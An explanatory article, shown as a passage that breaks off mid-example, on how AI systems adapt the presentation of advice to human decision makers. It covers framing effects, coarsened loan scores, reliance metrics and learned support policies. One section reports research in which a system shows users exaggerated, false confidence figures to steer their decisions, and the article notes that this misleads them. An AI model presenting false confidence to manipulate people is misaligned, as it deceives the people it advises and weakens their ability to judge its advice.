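# AI systems that adapt how information is presented to human decision makers

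## What it means for an AI system to adapt information to its reader

Adaptive presentation means choosing the format, detail, wording or emphasis of information to suit a particular person or situation. When an AI system does this for a decision maker (the person who receives the information and makes the final choice), two people with the same question may see different charts, different amounts of detail or different arguments for the same advice. Most research on AI-assisted decisions has studied a simpler, fixed design, in which the AI shows everyone its answer, often with its reasons, and the person accepts or overrides it. The results of that design have often been disappointing, and people struggle to make good use of AI explanations. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) suggests that this may be because the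 methods for generating explanations ignore how readers react to them.

ChatGPT's personal finance feature is an everyday example of an adaptive system. OpenAI introduced it as a preview for US Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026 (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to the Plus plan on 25 June. Once users connect their financial accounts, ChatGPT can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. Users can also mention things their accounts don't show, such as a loan from their parents, and ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations. Anthropic's Claude has a comparable feature, though *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two differ in their privacy settings.

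OpenAI's announcement shows two replies to the same request for help with saving a little more over the next few months. Without connected accounts, ChatGPT gives general tips, such as cutting takeaway meals from five a week to two, canceling unused subscriptions, and moving $75 a week into savings. With connected accounts, it refers to the user's $110,000 salary, tabulates spending since February, and proposes monthly caps of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping, with an automatic transfer of $500 to savings. Another example in the announcement uses the user's location, drawing on Chicago housing data for a five-year plan to buy a home.

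Both savings replies recommend spending less and automating the saving, so Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, treat them as one recommendation in two presentations. But the connected reply also includes advice that the generic one could not have given, such as which category to cut and by how much. Real products mix presentation with content in this way, so experimenters who want to isolate the effect of presentation have to hold the recommendation and the evidence fixed while they vary the rest.

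### What a system can change, and what it can respond to

The most basic thing a designer can vary is whether help appears at all. Some programming assistants use a model of the programmer to decide when to show a code suggestion. A designer can also vary the amount of detail, giving either a precise probability of 63% or only the statement that the probability is above 50%. The help can take the form of a table, a grid of dots, or a list of the factors behind a prediction. Wording and emphasis can vary too. ChatGPT could present the same savings plan to one user as a route to a first home and to another as a way out of debt.

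These choices can also change the information itself. Li and Yin describe earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who built a behaviour model (a statistical model that predicts what a person will decide when shown a given display). They used it to adjust the confidence level shown beside the AI's prediction, so people saw a different number from the one the AI computed. They wanted people's trust to match the AI's real accuracy.

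A system also needs something to adapt to. It may use fairly stable traits, such as personality, comfort with numbers, or need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. It may also use the person's current skill, which changes as they learn, or their past decisions, including how often they overruled the AI and turned out to be right. Adapting to the AI's uncertainty about the current case requires no personal data. For example, a system could show only an answer when uncertainty is low and a fuller explanation when it is high. A support policy is a rule that maps such facts about the person and the case to the kind of help shown.

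For conversational advice, Rahman and colleagues further distinguish between style-based personalisation, which adapts how the AI speaks to suit the user's personality, and context-based personalisation, which adapts the framing and emphasis of arguments to suit the user's circumstances and values. They class financial memories as context-based.

### How presentation alone changes choices

Adapting how information is presented matters because presentation often changes what people decide, as psychologists showed long before conversational AI. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the best-known demonstration, in which students chose between two programmes against an imagined disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 read that the cautious programme would save 200 people, while the risky one had a one-third chance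 of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the cautious programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the cautious programme, while the risky one had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the risky programme.

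Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, they valued a gain of x at x to the power 0.88. Two hundred lives saved for certain are then worth about 106 units, and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 93, so the sure thing wins. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 units and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and multiplies losses by a constant, but the constant falls on both options alike.)

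The risky-choice framing effect has held up well. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) estimates it at about 0.6 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to the share of people choosing an option rising from 36% to 64%. One of the datasets behind that estimate covers more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

A long-standing objection to the usual reading of this finding is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may reasonably take it to mean at least 200. The two wordings would then describe different programmes, and people who chose differently between them would not be inconsistent. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 US adults, using four scenarios with different stakes. With the standard descriptions, people took the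 gamble in 23.8% of choices when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. When both options spelled out the good and bad outcomes in full, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap shrank by more than half, to about ten percentage points. Both the reduction and the remaining gap matter to designers of adaptive displays, because any display that shortens its material has to leave something out.

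Tailored advice often stresses some relevant considerations over others, and seldom just replaces a description with an exact equivalent. Kühberger, following the political scientist James Druckman, calls this selective stress emphasis framing. For example, government aid to the poor can be accurately described as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. A person whose opinion changes with the description has not necessarily made a mistake, because each description brings up a different reason. Some changes of wording have little effect. Kühberger finds little consistent evidence that it matters whether a persuasive message stresses the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, and early meta-analyses put that effect at about 0.1 standard deviations.

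Presentation can also help people get things right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, worked with problems like this one. Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of those with cancer and for 9.6% of those without. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have the disease? The calculation runs:

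(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

In an earlier study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%.

Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts of cases from a single population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is still 7.8%. The reader needs just one addition and one division on whole numbers, and no longer has to keep the 1% base rate in mind, because the counts already include it.

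Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students in Salzburg, and each student worked on every problem in two versions a week apart. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. With probabilities, 16% of answers were correct, or 28% in a shorter version of the problems with fewer figures to combine. With natural frequencies, 46% were correct, or 50% in the shorter version.

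Later work suggests that the benefit is real but smaller than it first appeared. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which natural frequencies raised the share of correct solutions from 4% to 24%. In their own study, many participants translated the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the advantage of the format.

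The gain also depends on the reader, which is a reason to adapt information to the individual. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students went from 7% correct to 45% with natural frequencies, on average over four tasks. According to the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, natural frequencies helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers, and grids that display the counts helped patients with weak number skills more than other patients. A system with a measure of a reader's numeracy could use it to choose the format. But Kühberger reviewed attempts to predict susceptibility to framing from thinking styles, including need for cognition, and found no consistent relationship, so a designer may know that a display works better for some people without knowing which measurement will identify them.

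### Measuring whether people use advice well

The mammogram problem has a right answer, so a researcher can score a display by counting correct solutions. Scoring is more complicated when an AI gives advice, because the advice may be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines the usual terms. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right, measured as the share of correct recommendations that a person rejects. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone, which is the result designers usually hope for.

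Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of an AI that is right in 75 of them.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 70 (correct decision) | 5 (wrong decision) | 75 |
| AI is wrong | 15 (wrong decision) | 10 (correct decision) | 25 |

With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The person therefore decides 70 + 10 = 80 cases correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Over-reliance is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and under-reliance is 5 out of 75, or about 7%.

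The pair's 80% is higher than the AI's 75%, but the pair is complementary only if it also scores higher than the person would have alone. That would be true if the person would have scored 70% unaided, but not if they would have scored 85%.

In general, if a is the AI's accuracy, o is over-reliance and u is under-reliance, the accuracy of the final decisions is a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o). This exceeds a only when (1 − a)(1 − o) is greater than a × u, which means the person must correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct recommendations. In the example, they correct ten errors and introduce five. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95 times in 100 and over-reliance is still 60%, the person corrects only two errors, and the pair does worse than the AI alone if the person rejects more than about 2% of the correct recommendations.

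Accuracy alone would not show most of this. Another person might follow 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Their accuracy is also 80%, but their over-reliance and under-reliance are both 20%. Someone who accepts most of the AI's errors needs help noticing them, while someone who rejects a fifth of its correct recommendations may need a better reason to believe them. A single fixed display is unlikely to suit both people, and a designer can use the two rates to see which way each of them errs.

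Under these measures, people count as over-reliant even if they would have reached the AI's wrong answer unaided. Researchers can check whether the advice changed a person's answer by asking for a decision before and after it, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used a sequential design. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so their results may not apply to doctors or officers.

Asking people how much they trust the AI can't replace any of this. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and the two don't always match. A user may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but still have to depend on it.

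### Decisions without a correct answer

Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined only where advice can be right or wrong. They do not apply to the disease problem, because both programmes save 200 people on average and whether to accept the gamble depends on one's attitude to risk. Rahman and colleagues, using a term from Elwyn and colleagues, call such decisions preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are defensible and the best one depends on how the person weighs the benefits and risks. Their example is ranking three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, chosen to be about equally good long-term investments. Before hearing from any AI, their participants between them produced all six possible orderings.

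If an AI argues for one of the six and a participant moves towards it, a researcher can measure how far they moved. The movement is evidence that the AI influenced the participant, but not that the decision improved. The participant may have met a consideration they had overlooked, or may simply have given way to a well-targeted argument. So researchers can't count agreement with the AI as success here, although they can in a case where the AI is right.

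Tversky and Kahneman provide one test that still works, which is that a preference should not reverse when only the description changes. Researchers can apply it without knowing which option is best, but it works only for equivalent descriptions, and most tailored arguments differ in what they emphasise. For those, researchers have to check whether the choice fits the person's own priorities. They also have to check whether the influence worked through reasons the person could inspect and reject, or through manipulation, which bypasses or impairs their reasoning.

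A single piece of advice can call for both kinds of evaluation. In OpenAI's savings example, the user must decide whether to give up restaurant meals or clothes, but the savings from a cap can be calculated. The reply lists savings of $200 a month from a $450 dining cap, but the user spent $1,620 on dining over 14 weeks, or about $500 a month, so the cap would save about $50. The same calculation for all five categories gives roughly half of the $705 a month promised in the plan, unless spending would otherwise have risen.

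## Choosing how much of an AI estimate to show

When an AI estimates that a loan applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, a designer can show the loan officer that figure or say only that the chance is above 50%. The second message carries less information, and it would never improve the decisions of someone who reasoned perfectly. But people often weigh an AI's estimate badly against their own, and then a vaguer message can lead to better decisions. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) sets out when this should happen and tests it on people who work in lending. Coarsening means replacing a precise AI score with a few categories, such as above or below 50%. It is calibrated when the designer calculates where to put the dividing line.

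Suppose, for example, that a correct approval and a correct refusal are worth the same, so the officer should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Suppose also that the AI has already used everything the officer knows, so its score is the best estimate available. The officer doesn't realise this. They average the score with their own estimate and approve if the result is above 0.5.

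The AI gives one applicant a score of 0.6, and the officer's own estimate is 0.3. The officer averages the two, gets 0.45, and wrongly refuses because the result is below 0.5. If the officer is told only that the score is "above 50%", they have to guess it. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the officer can guess 0.75, the average of all scores above 0.5. Averaging that with 0.3 gives 0.525, so the officer approves.

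The next applicant has a score of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.2. With the exact score, the officer gets 0.55 and approves. With the coarse message, they get 0.475 and refuse, because the message doesn't show how strong this applicant is.

In this example, the coarse message helps an officer whose estimates are usually close to the AI's scores, because it corrects mistakes only where the two differ by less than 0.5 and creates them only where they differ by more than 0.5. If the officer's estimates were random numbers unrelated to the scores, the coarse message would lower accuracy from about 67% to 62.5%. It would create as many mistakes as it corrected, but the new ones would involve applicants about whom the AI was more certain.

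### Where to put the threshold

Dreyfuss and Hoong's model has a Sender, such as a bank manager who controls what the AI displays, and a Receiver, the loan officer. The Sender has the AI's signal, s, and the Receiver forms their own signal, r, by reading the application. The Sender announces in advance a rule for turning s into a message. The Receiver then sees the message, combines it with r, and approves or refuses the loan. Both want the same outcome, but they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The Sender is a Bayesian, meaning they combine the signals exactly as probability theory requires. The Receiver can depart from this in almost any way, as long as a higher s or r never makes them think repayment is less likely.

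Each AI score then sets the lowest private estimate at which the Receiver approves. The officer in the example approves when r is above 1 − s, while a Bayesian would ignore r and approve when s is above 0.5. The disagreement regions are the cases where these two rules give different answers. Coarsening pools a score from a disagreement region with scores on which the two rules agree, for example by sending the same message for 0.6 and 0.9.

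If the Receiver is already a Bayesian, the Sender should reveal the exact score. If the Receiver is not, and the Sender knows r, the best message has only two categories and always does better than the exact score. For example, an officer whose estimate is 0.2 would need an exact score above 0.8 to approve. A Sender who knew that estimate could instead say "above 65%", and the officer would approve because scores above 0.65 average 0.825.

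Asking officers for their estimate on every case and moving the threshold to suit would often be impractical. For a Sender who doesn't know r and must use one threshold throughout, the best choice is approximately the AI-only boundary, the score at which someone who knew nothing else would be indifferent between approving and refusing. If a repaid loan earns b and a default costs c, approving an applicant whose chance of repaying is p is worth

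p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is zero when p = c / (b + c). With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, it is 0.8.

The argument for this threshold rests on two effects of the Sender moving it. First, the message changes for applicants near the threshold. This effect alone would put the threshold at the break-even score. Second, the set of officers who follow the message changes, because "above 70%" persuades some people whom "above 50%" does not. The approximation is good when small movements of the threshold hardly affect who follows, and when the followers' private estimates are typical of everyone's. In the example, officers with estimates between 0.25 and 0.75 follow the 50% message and the rest act on their own view, so the message loses optimists and pessimists equally.

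This result identifies the best place for a single cut. It does not prove that the cut beats the exact score, and for the random estimates the cut does not. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat that comparison as a question for experiment.

### The experiment with loan specialists

They recruited about 150 US loan officers, underwriters and processors in October and November 2024, and 149 finished. These specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. Each reviewed simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records show who repaid on time. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided ten cases under each of five conditions, in random order, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. The specialists and the AI both had the applicant's income, age, time in current job, loan details and three credit scores.

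| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact AI score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold, which the theory had selected, gave a gain of 4 points over the exact score and 6 over no AI. Specialists with the other two thresholds did about as well as those with no AI, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI's score would have been right 82% of the time.

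The 4-point gain has a standard error of 1.7, so the true gain could plausibly be from under 1 point to about 7. Adjusting for differences in which applications people saw reduces the estimated gain to 2.9 points. A larger study would have narrowed the range, but the planned sample fell from 300 people to 150, according to the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials.

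Specialists also worked faster with the coarse message based on the 50% threshold, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about three seconds less than with the exact score. Accuracy improved mostly because they approved good applicants they would otherwise have refused, especially when the specialists' own estimate was between 34% and 66%.

Some people benefited much more than others. Men and women did about equally well without AI, but with the 50% threshold men gained 9.5 points and women 2.6. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind their colleagues and made up about half of that gap. People who thought they had little private insight also gained more, which makes sense because no participant had any. These differences are less certain than the main result because the study had only 149 people.

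Dreyfuss and Hoong also tested participants for biases. Those who tended to give AI estimates too little weight benefited more from coarsening, as the theory predicts. But a measure of correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence, predicted neither accuracy nor gains from coarsening. The paper uses correlation neglect as its main illustration of how coarsening helps when officers have no extra information, so the experiment provides better evidence that coarsening helps than that correlation neglect is the reason.

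When offered a choice at the end, more participants chose the exact score (69) than a two-category message (45), and 35 chose no AI at all. The advantage of coarse messages may also not carry over to other tasks. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in a 2025 study of online participants checking facts, found no benefit from coarsening over showing the full AI estimate. That study used a different task, different people and a different form of coarsening, which gave people the average score within each category, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflict.

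### Thresholds for individual officers

Because specialists responded so differently, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated what would happen if each had their own threshold. Ten decisions per condition are too few to describe a person reliably, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's decision rule partly from their own choices and partly from those of people with similar characteristics. They then simulated each specialist's decisions on 1,000 new applications. Under the model's assignments, 55% of the specialists stayed at the 50% threshold, 30% moved to 70%, and 15% moved to 30%. The model predicted that accuracy would rise by another 2.5 points.

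No specialist had yet worked with a threshold chosen in this way, so the 2.5 points are a prediction that depends on the model being right. A second experiment, registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), was meant to test this prediction. In it, 200 to 300 loan specialists would first make decisions under all five conditions. Half would then receive personal thresholds, a quarter the 50% threshold, and a quarter one of the policies that had worked best on average in the first stage. Including the last group helps separate the value of fitting the threshold to the individual from the value of having more data.

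The trial was due to end on 14 June 2025. Its registration, last updated two weeks before that date, lists it as ongoing and includes no results. A revised abstract of *Calibrated Coarsening*, posted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, still describes one loan experiment, and its only claim about personal thresholds is that they "can further improve outcomes". The evidence for personal thresholds therefore still comes from the simulation.

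### When the officer knows something the AI does not

In the loan experiment, a specialist's own estimate did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. Specialists would therefore have done best by following the AI, and the coarse message worked by bringing people closer to doing so. Banks usually keep loan officers partly in the hope that their judgment adds information the score lacks.

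Someone with evidence of their own needs the exact score to judge whether that evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a loan officer learns in an interview that an applicant has just lost a major customer. Such news is three times as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay, so it divides the odds of repayment by three. For an applicant with a score of 0.6, the odds fall from 3:2 to 1:2, a 33% chance of repaying. For an applicant with a score of 0.9, they fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. The officer should refuse the first and approve the second. If both come with only the message "above 50%", an officer who assumes the average score of 0.75 gets even odds for each and can't tell them apart.

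Evidence from real lending suggests that officers do have such information, though they don't always use it well. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2014) reported that the average loan officer at one lender added about three times their own pay in annual profit, compared with an algorithm that used over 700 data points per borrower but was limited to hard information such as financial records. The AI in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether a Chinese company should lend to a small business, and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

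Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans that the company approved in 2024 and compared the profit on each with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but some of their losses were large, and on average their changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers added more value when their written comments contained soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a son's willingness to help with interest payments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, when the application was complex, and when they were likely to be tired. The data cover only approved loans, so they can't show whether officers were right to reject other applicants.

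People may need more detail about an AI's estimate to make better use of soft information. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more often right, because they could spot cases where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Lu found that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, though too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing only "above 50%" would have hidden the factors these evaluators used.

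Coarsening has good support when the officer has nothing to add and gives the AI too little weight. We can't tell from the loan experiment whether it would help officers who have useful private information. Dreyfuss and Hoong wrote in July 2025 that they were running experiments in which people had information the AI lacked, such as interviews.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An officer who has some private information usually also has information in common with the AI, and this overlap causes a separate problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If the two rely on separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%.

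Now suppose the doctor and the AI base their flags on the same X-ray and read it the same way. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor with correlation neglect treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and believes the chance is 83.1%.

To find out when this mistake makes AI help harmful, Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI who both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. Their overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The strength of each source is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Write P for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, H for the person's own information, A for the AI's, and T for the sum of all three. A person who treats the AI as independent then has an expected squared error of

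1/T + 2λA/T²

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(P + H). When less than half of the AI's information is redundant, AI help always reduces the error, even for someone with this bias. When more than half is redundant, it helps only if A exceeds (2λ − 1)(P + H). A weaker AI increases the error because it adds too little new information to make up for the double counting.

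With P and H both equal to 1 and an overlap of 60%, the errors are as follows. Lower is better.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The weakest AI makes the person perform slightly worse. The middle one produces complementarity, meaning that the person with the AI does better than either alone. The strongest still helps the person, but it would do better by itself. As the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, the range of AI strengths that produces complementarity shrinks, and with these values it disappears once 75% of the AI's information is redundant. Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong AI will always do better alone, but they assume that people never learn to correct the bias.

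The loan experiment resembles the last row, since the exact score helped specialists slightly, but the AI alone would have done much better. However, other mistakes, such as a general reluctance to believe an algorithm, would produce the same pattern, and the specialists' measured correlation neglect did not predict their results.

If double counting is the problem, a designer can address it without hiding the exact score. Amin and colleagues suggest displays that separate what is new in the AI's estimate from what the decision maker already knows, and AI systems trained to predict what people miss. Their paper is theoretical and does not test either idea on people.

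### Changing the confidence that people see

A designer can also show a precise number but alter it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then move their marker. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for an AI, and was right about 80% of the time. People moved their marker only about half the time, and their final accuracy was between 74% and 77%, so they would have done better by following the advice more.

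Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their behaviour model to these responses to predict whether a person will move the marker and, if so, how far. To adjust the displayed confidence, they convert the AI's confidence to log-odds, multiply the absolute value by one number, add another, and convert the result back to a probability. The recommended answer stays the same. They choose the two numbers that the model predicts will make people's final answers most accurate. For instance, multiplying by one and adding one displays 60% confidence as 80%, and never shows less than 73%. In tests with new participants, showing more confidence than was warranted improved people's final answers.

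The method exaggerates wrong advice as well as right advice, and the behaviour model predicted that people would be most likely to move their marker when the advice was confident and wrong. The method is therefore likely to help only where the advice is more accurate than people's own judgement, and elsewhere it would increase over-reliance. It also gives people a false number, whereas describing a score of 60% as "above 50%" is true, though it could still be manipulative. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead and do not recommend it for practical use.

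An accurate number can also be unhelpful if it doesn't fit with the reader's own confidence. Suppose an AI displays 60% for a large group of cases, and the predicted outcome happens in 60% of them. The AI is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But suppose the outcome happens in 70% of the cases where the reader thought it unlikely and 50% of those where they thought it likely. A reader who sensibly gives more credence to an outcome that both they and the AI think likely will then rank these cases in the wrong order.

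Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure this problem as the largest drop in the true probability that can occur while neither the person's confidence nor the AI's falls. In the example it is 0.2. Their earlier *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that one remedy is multicalibration, which here means making the AI's confidence accurate separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The system would show 70% to the person who thought the outcome unlikely and 50% to the person who thought it likely. Both numbers are accurate for their cases, but the system must ask for the person's view before choosing between them.

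The 2025 study tested this with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see fewer red cards when the pile held more of them than the AI's confidence suggested. When players' first guess was the worse one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often. However, the groups saw different samples of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

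A fourth group provides a fairer test. These players saw the same kinds of cards as the least aligned group, but with AI confidence corrected by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. They chose the better colour in the end about 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. The evidence of improvement was strong for players whose first guess was right, whom the corrected AI misled less often, but weak for those whose first guess was wrong. The correction only reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a fuller correction to help more.

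Alignment may also help people learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that when the two kinds of confidence are perfectly aligned, the best way of combining them can be learned more efficiently. But *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's confidence in their own judgement shifts towards the confidence that an AI displays. If so, a correction fitted to people's confidence before they used the system could become less accurate as they use it, and the designer would have to keep measuring that confidence.

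## Choosing which kind of help each person gets

Coarsening and altered confidence scores change one number in a display, but everyone still gets the same kind of help on every case. A system can also choose the kind of help, for example by giving one person a recommendation, another only the reasons, and a third nothing. Researchers first tried to match information to users' personalities in the 1970s, but by 1983 a review in a leading management journal had concluded that the attempt had failed.

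### The cognitive-style debate

Management information systems are software that supplies managers with reports and figures. Researchers hoped to fit these systems to each user's cognitive style, their habitual way of taking in information and solving problems. *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations* (1973) describes an experiment with graduate students and practising managers on whether their cognitive style and the style of a written report affected how readily they accepted the report's recommendations. *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems* (1977) proposes testing users' cognitive style, resistance to change and tolerance of stress before modifying a system.

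*The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance* (1979) describes a larger experiment, with 403 participants. They took the Embedded Figures Test, which asks people to find a simple shape hidden in a complex one, and the researchers classed them as high or low analytic based on their scores. Participants then ranked five reports by how difficult they expected each to be to use, and answered 20 questions.

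*A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research* (1980) accepted that cognitive style influences how people process information, but attributed the field's inconclusive results to weak theory, poorly validated tests and faulty research designs. Huber reviewed the literature in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs* (1983) and concluded that existing research gave designers no satisfactory basis for practical guidelines and that further research was unlikely to provide one. Robey's reply, *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, accepted both conclusions but argued that awareness of style could still be useful during system development.

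Huber considered a trait useful only if designers could tell from it what to show a person, and if showing that improved the person's decision. A correlation between the trait and how people read reports was not enough.

In newer methods, which don't need a theory of style, researchers record how people decide with different kinds of help, and an algorithm identifies which kind was associated with the best results. But most of these systems adapt to the case as well as to the person, so they can outperform a fixed design just by withholding the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong. To find out whether adapting to the person adds anything, experimenters need to compare the system with one that adapts only to the case.

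### Learning a support policy from past decisions

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns which actions earn the most reward. "Offline" means that the algorithm learned from recorded decisions instead of experimenting on people as they used it.

Participants chose between two sets of exercises for fictional people. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who is obese and wants to become more flexible and lose weight. He prefers to exercise alone and indoors. The first set is pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the second is running, dancing and rope skipping. An exercise expert had decided which set was better in each case. The simulated AI might recommend the first set because "pilates supports flexibility goals". When it was wrong, it gave a true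 but unhelpful reason for choosing the worse set, such as that running would make the person work as hard as they could.

The system describes each decision by five facts, which together make up the state.

| Part of the state | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Which consideration makes one set better: intensity, goal, medical condition or safety | 4 |
| AI uncertainty | Whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong | 2 |
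| Current knowledge | Whether the person has got at least about 60% of earlier questions on this concept right | 2 |
| Initial skill | Whether the person did well or badly on three unaided questions at the start | 2 |
| Need for cognition | High or low score on four questionnaire items | 2 |

That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each, the system can take one of four actions: show nothing, show only the explanation, show a recommendation with the explanation, or offer a button that reveals both on request.

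The reward for an action is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. The other outcome, d, is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0, where only the current decision counts, and 1, where only learning counts.

The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes that action in that state. After each recorded decision, the algorithm moves the entry a small step towards what happened:

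Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. It starts at 0.1 and shrinks with each pass through the data. The next question puts the person in state s′, and "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest entry for that state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Buçinca and colleagues used λ = 0 and γ = 0 for a policy that maximises immediate accuracy, and λ = 1 and γ = 0.99 for one that maximises learning.

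Suppose both policies have an entry of 0.50 for "explanation only" in some state. A participant in that state sees an explanation and chooses the wrong set, but later gets the test question right. For the accuracy policy, the reward is 0, so the entry falls to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.45. For the learning policy, the reward is 1. If the best entry for the next state is 0.60, the entry rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50), or about 0.61.

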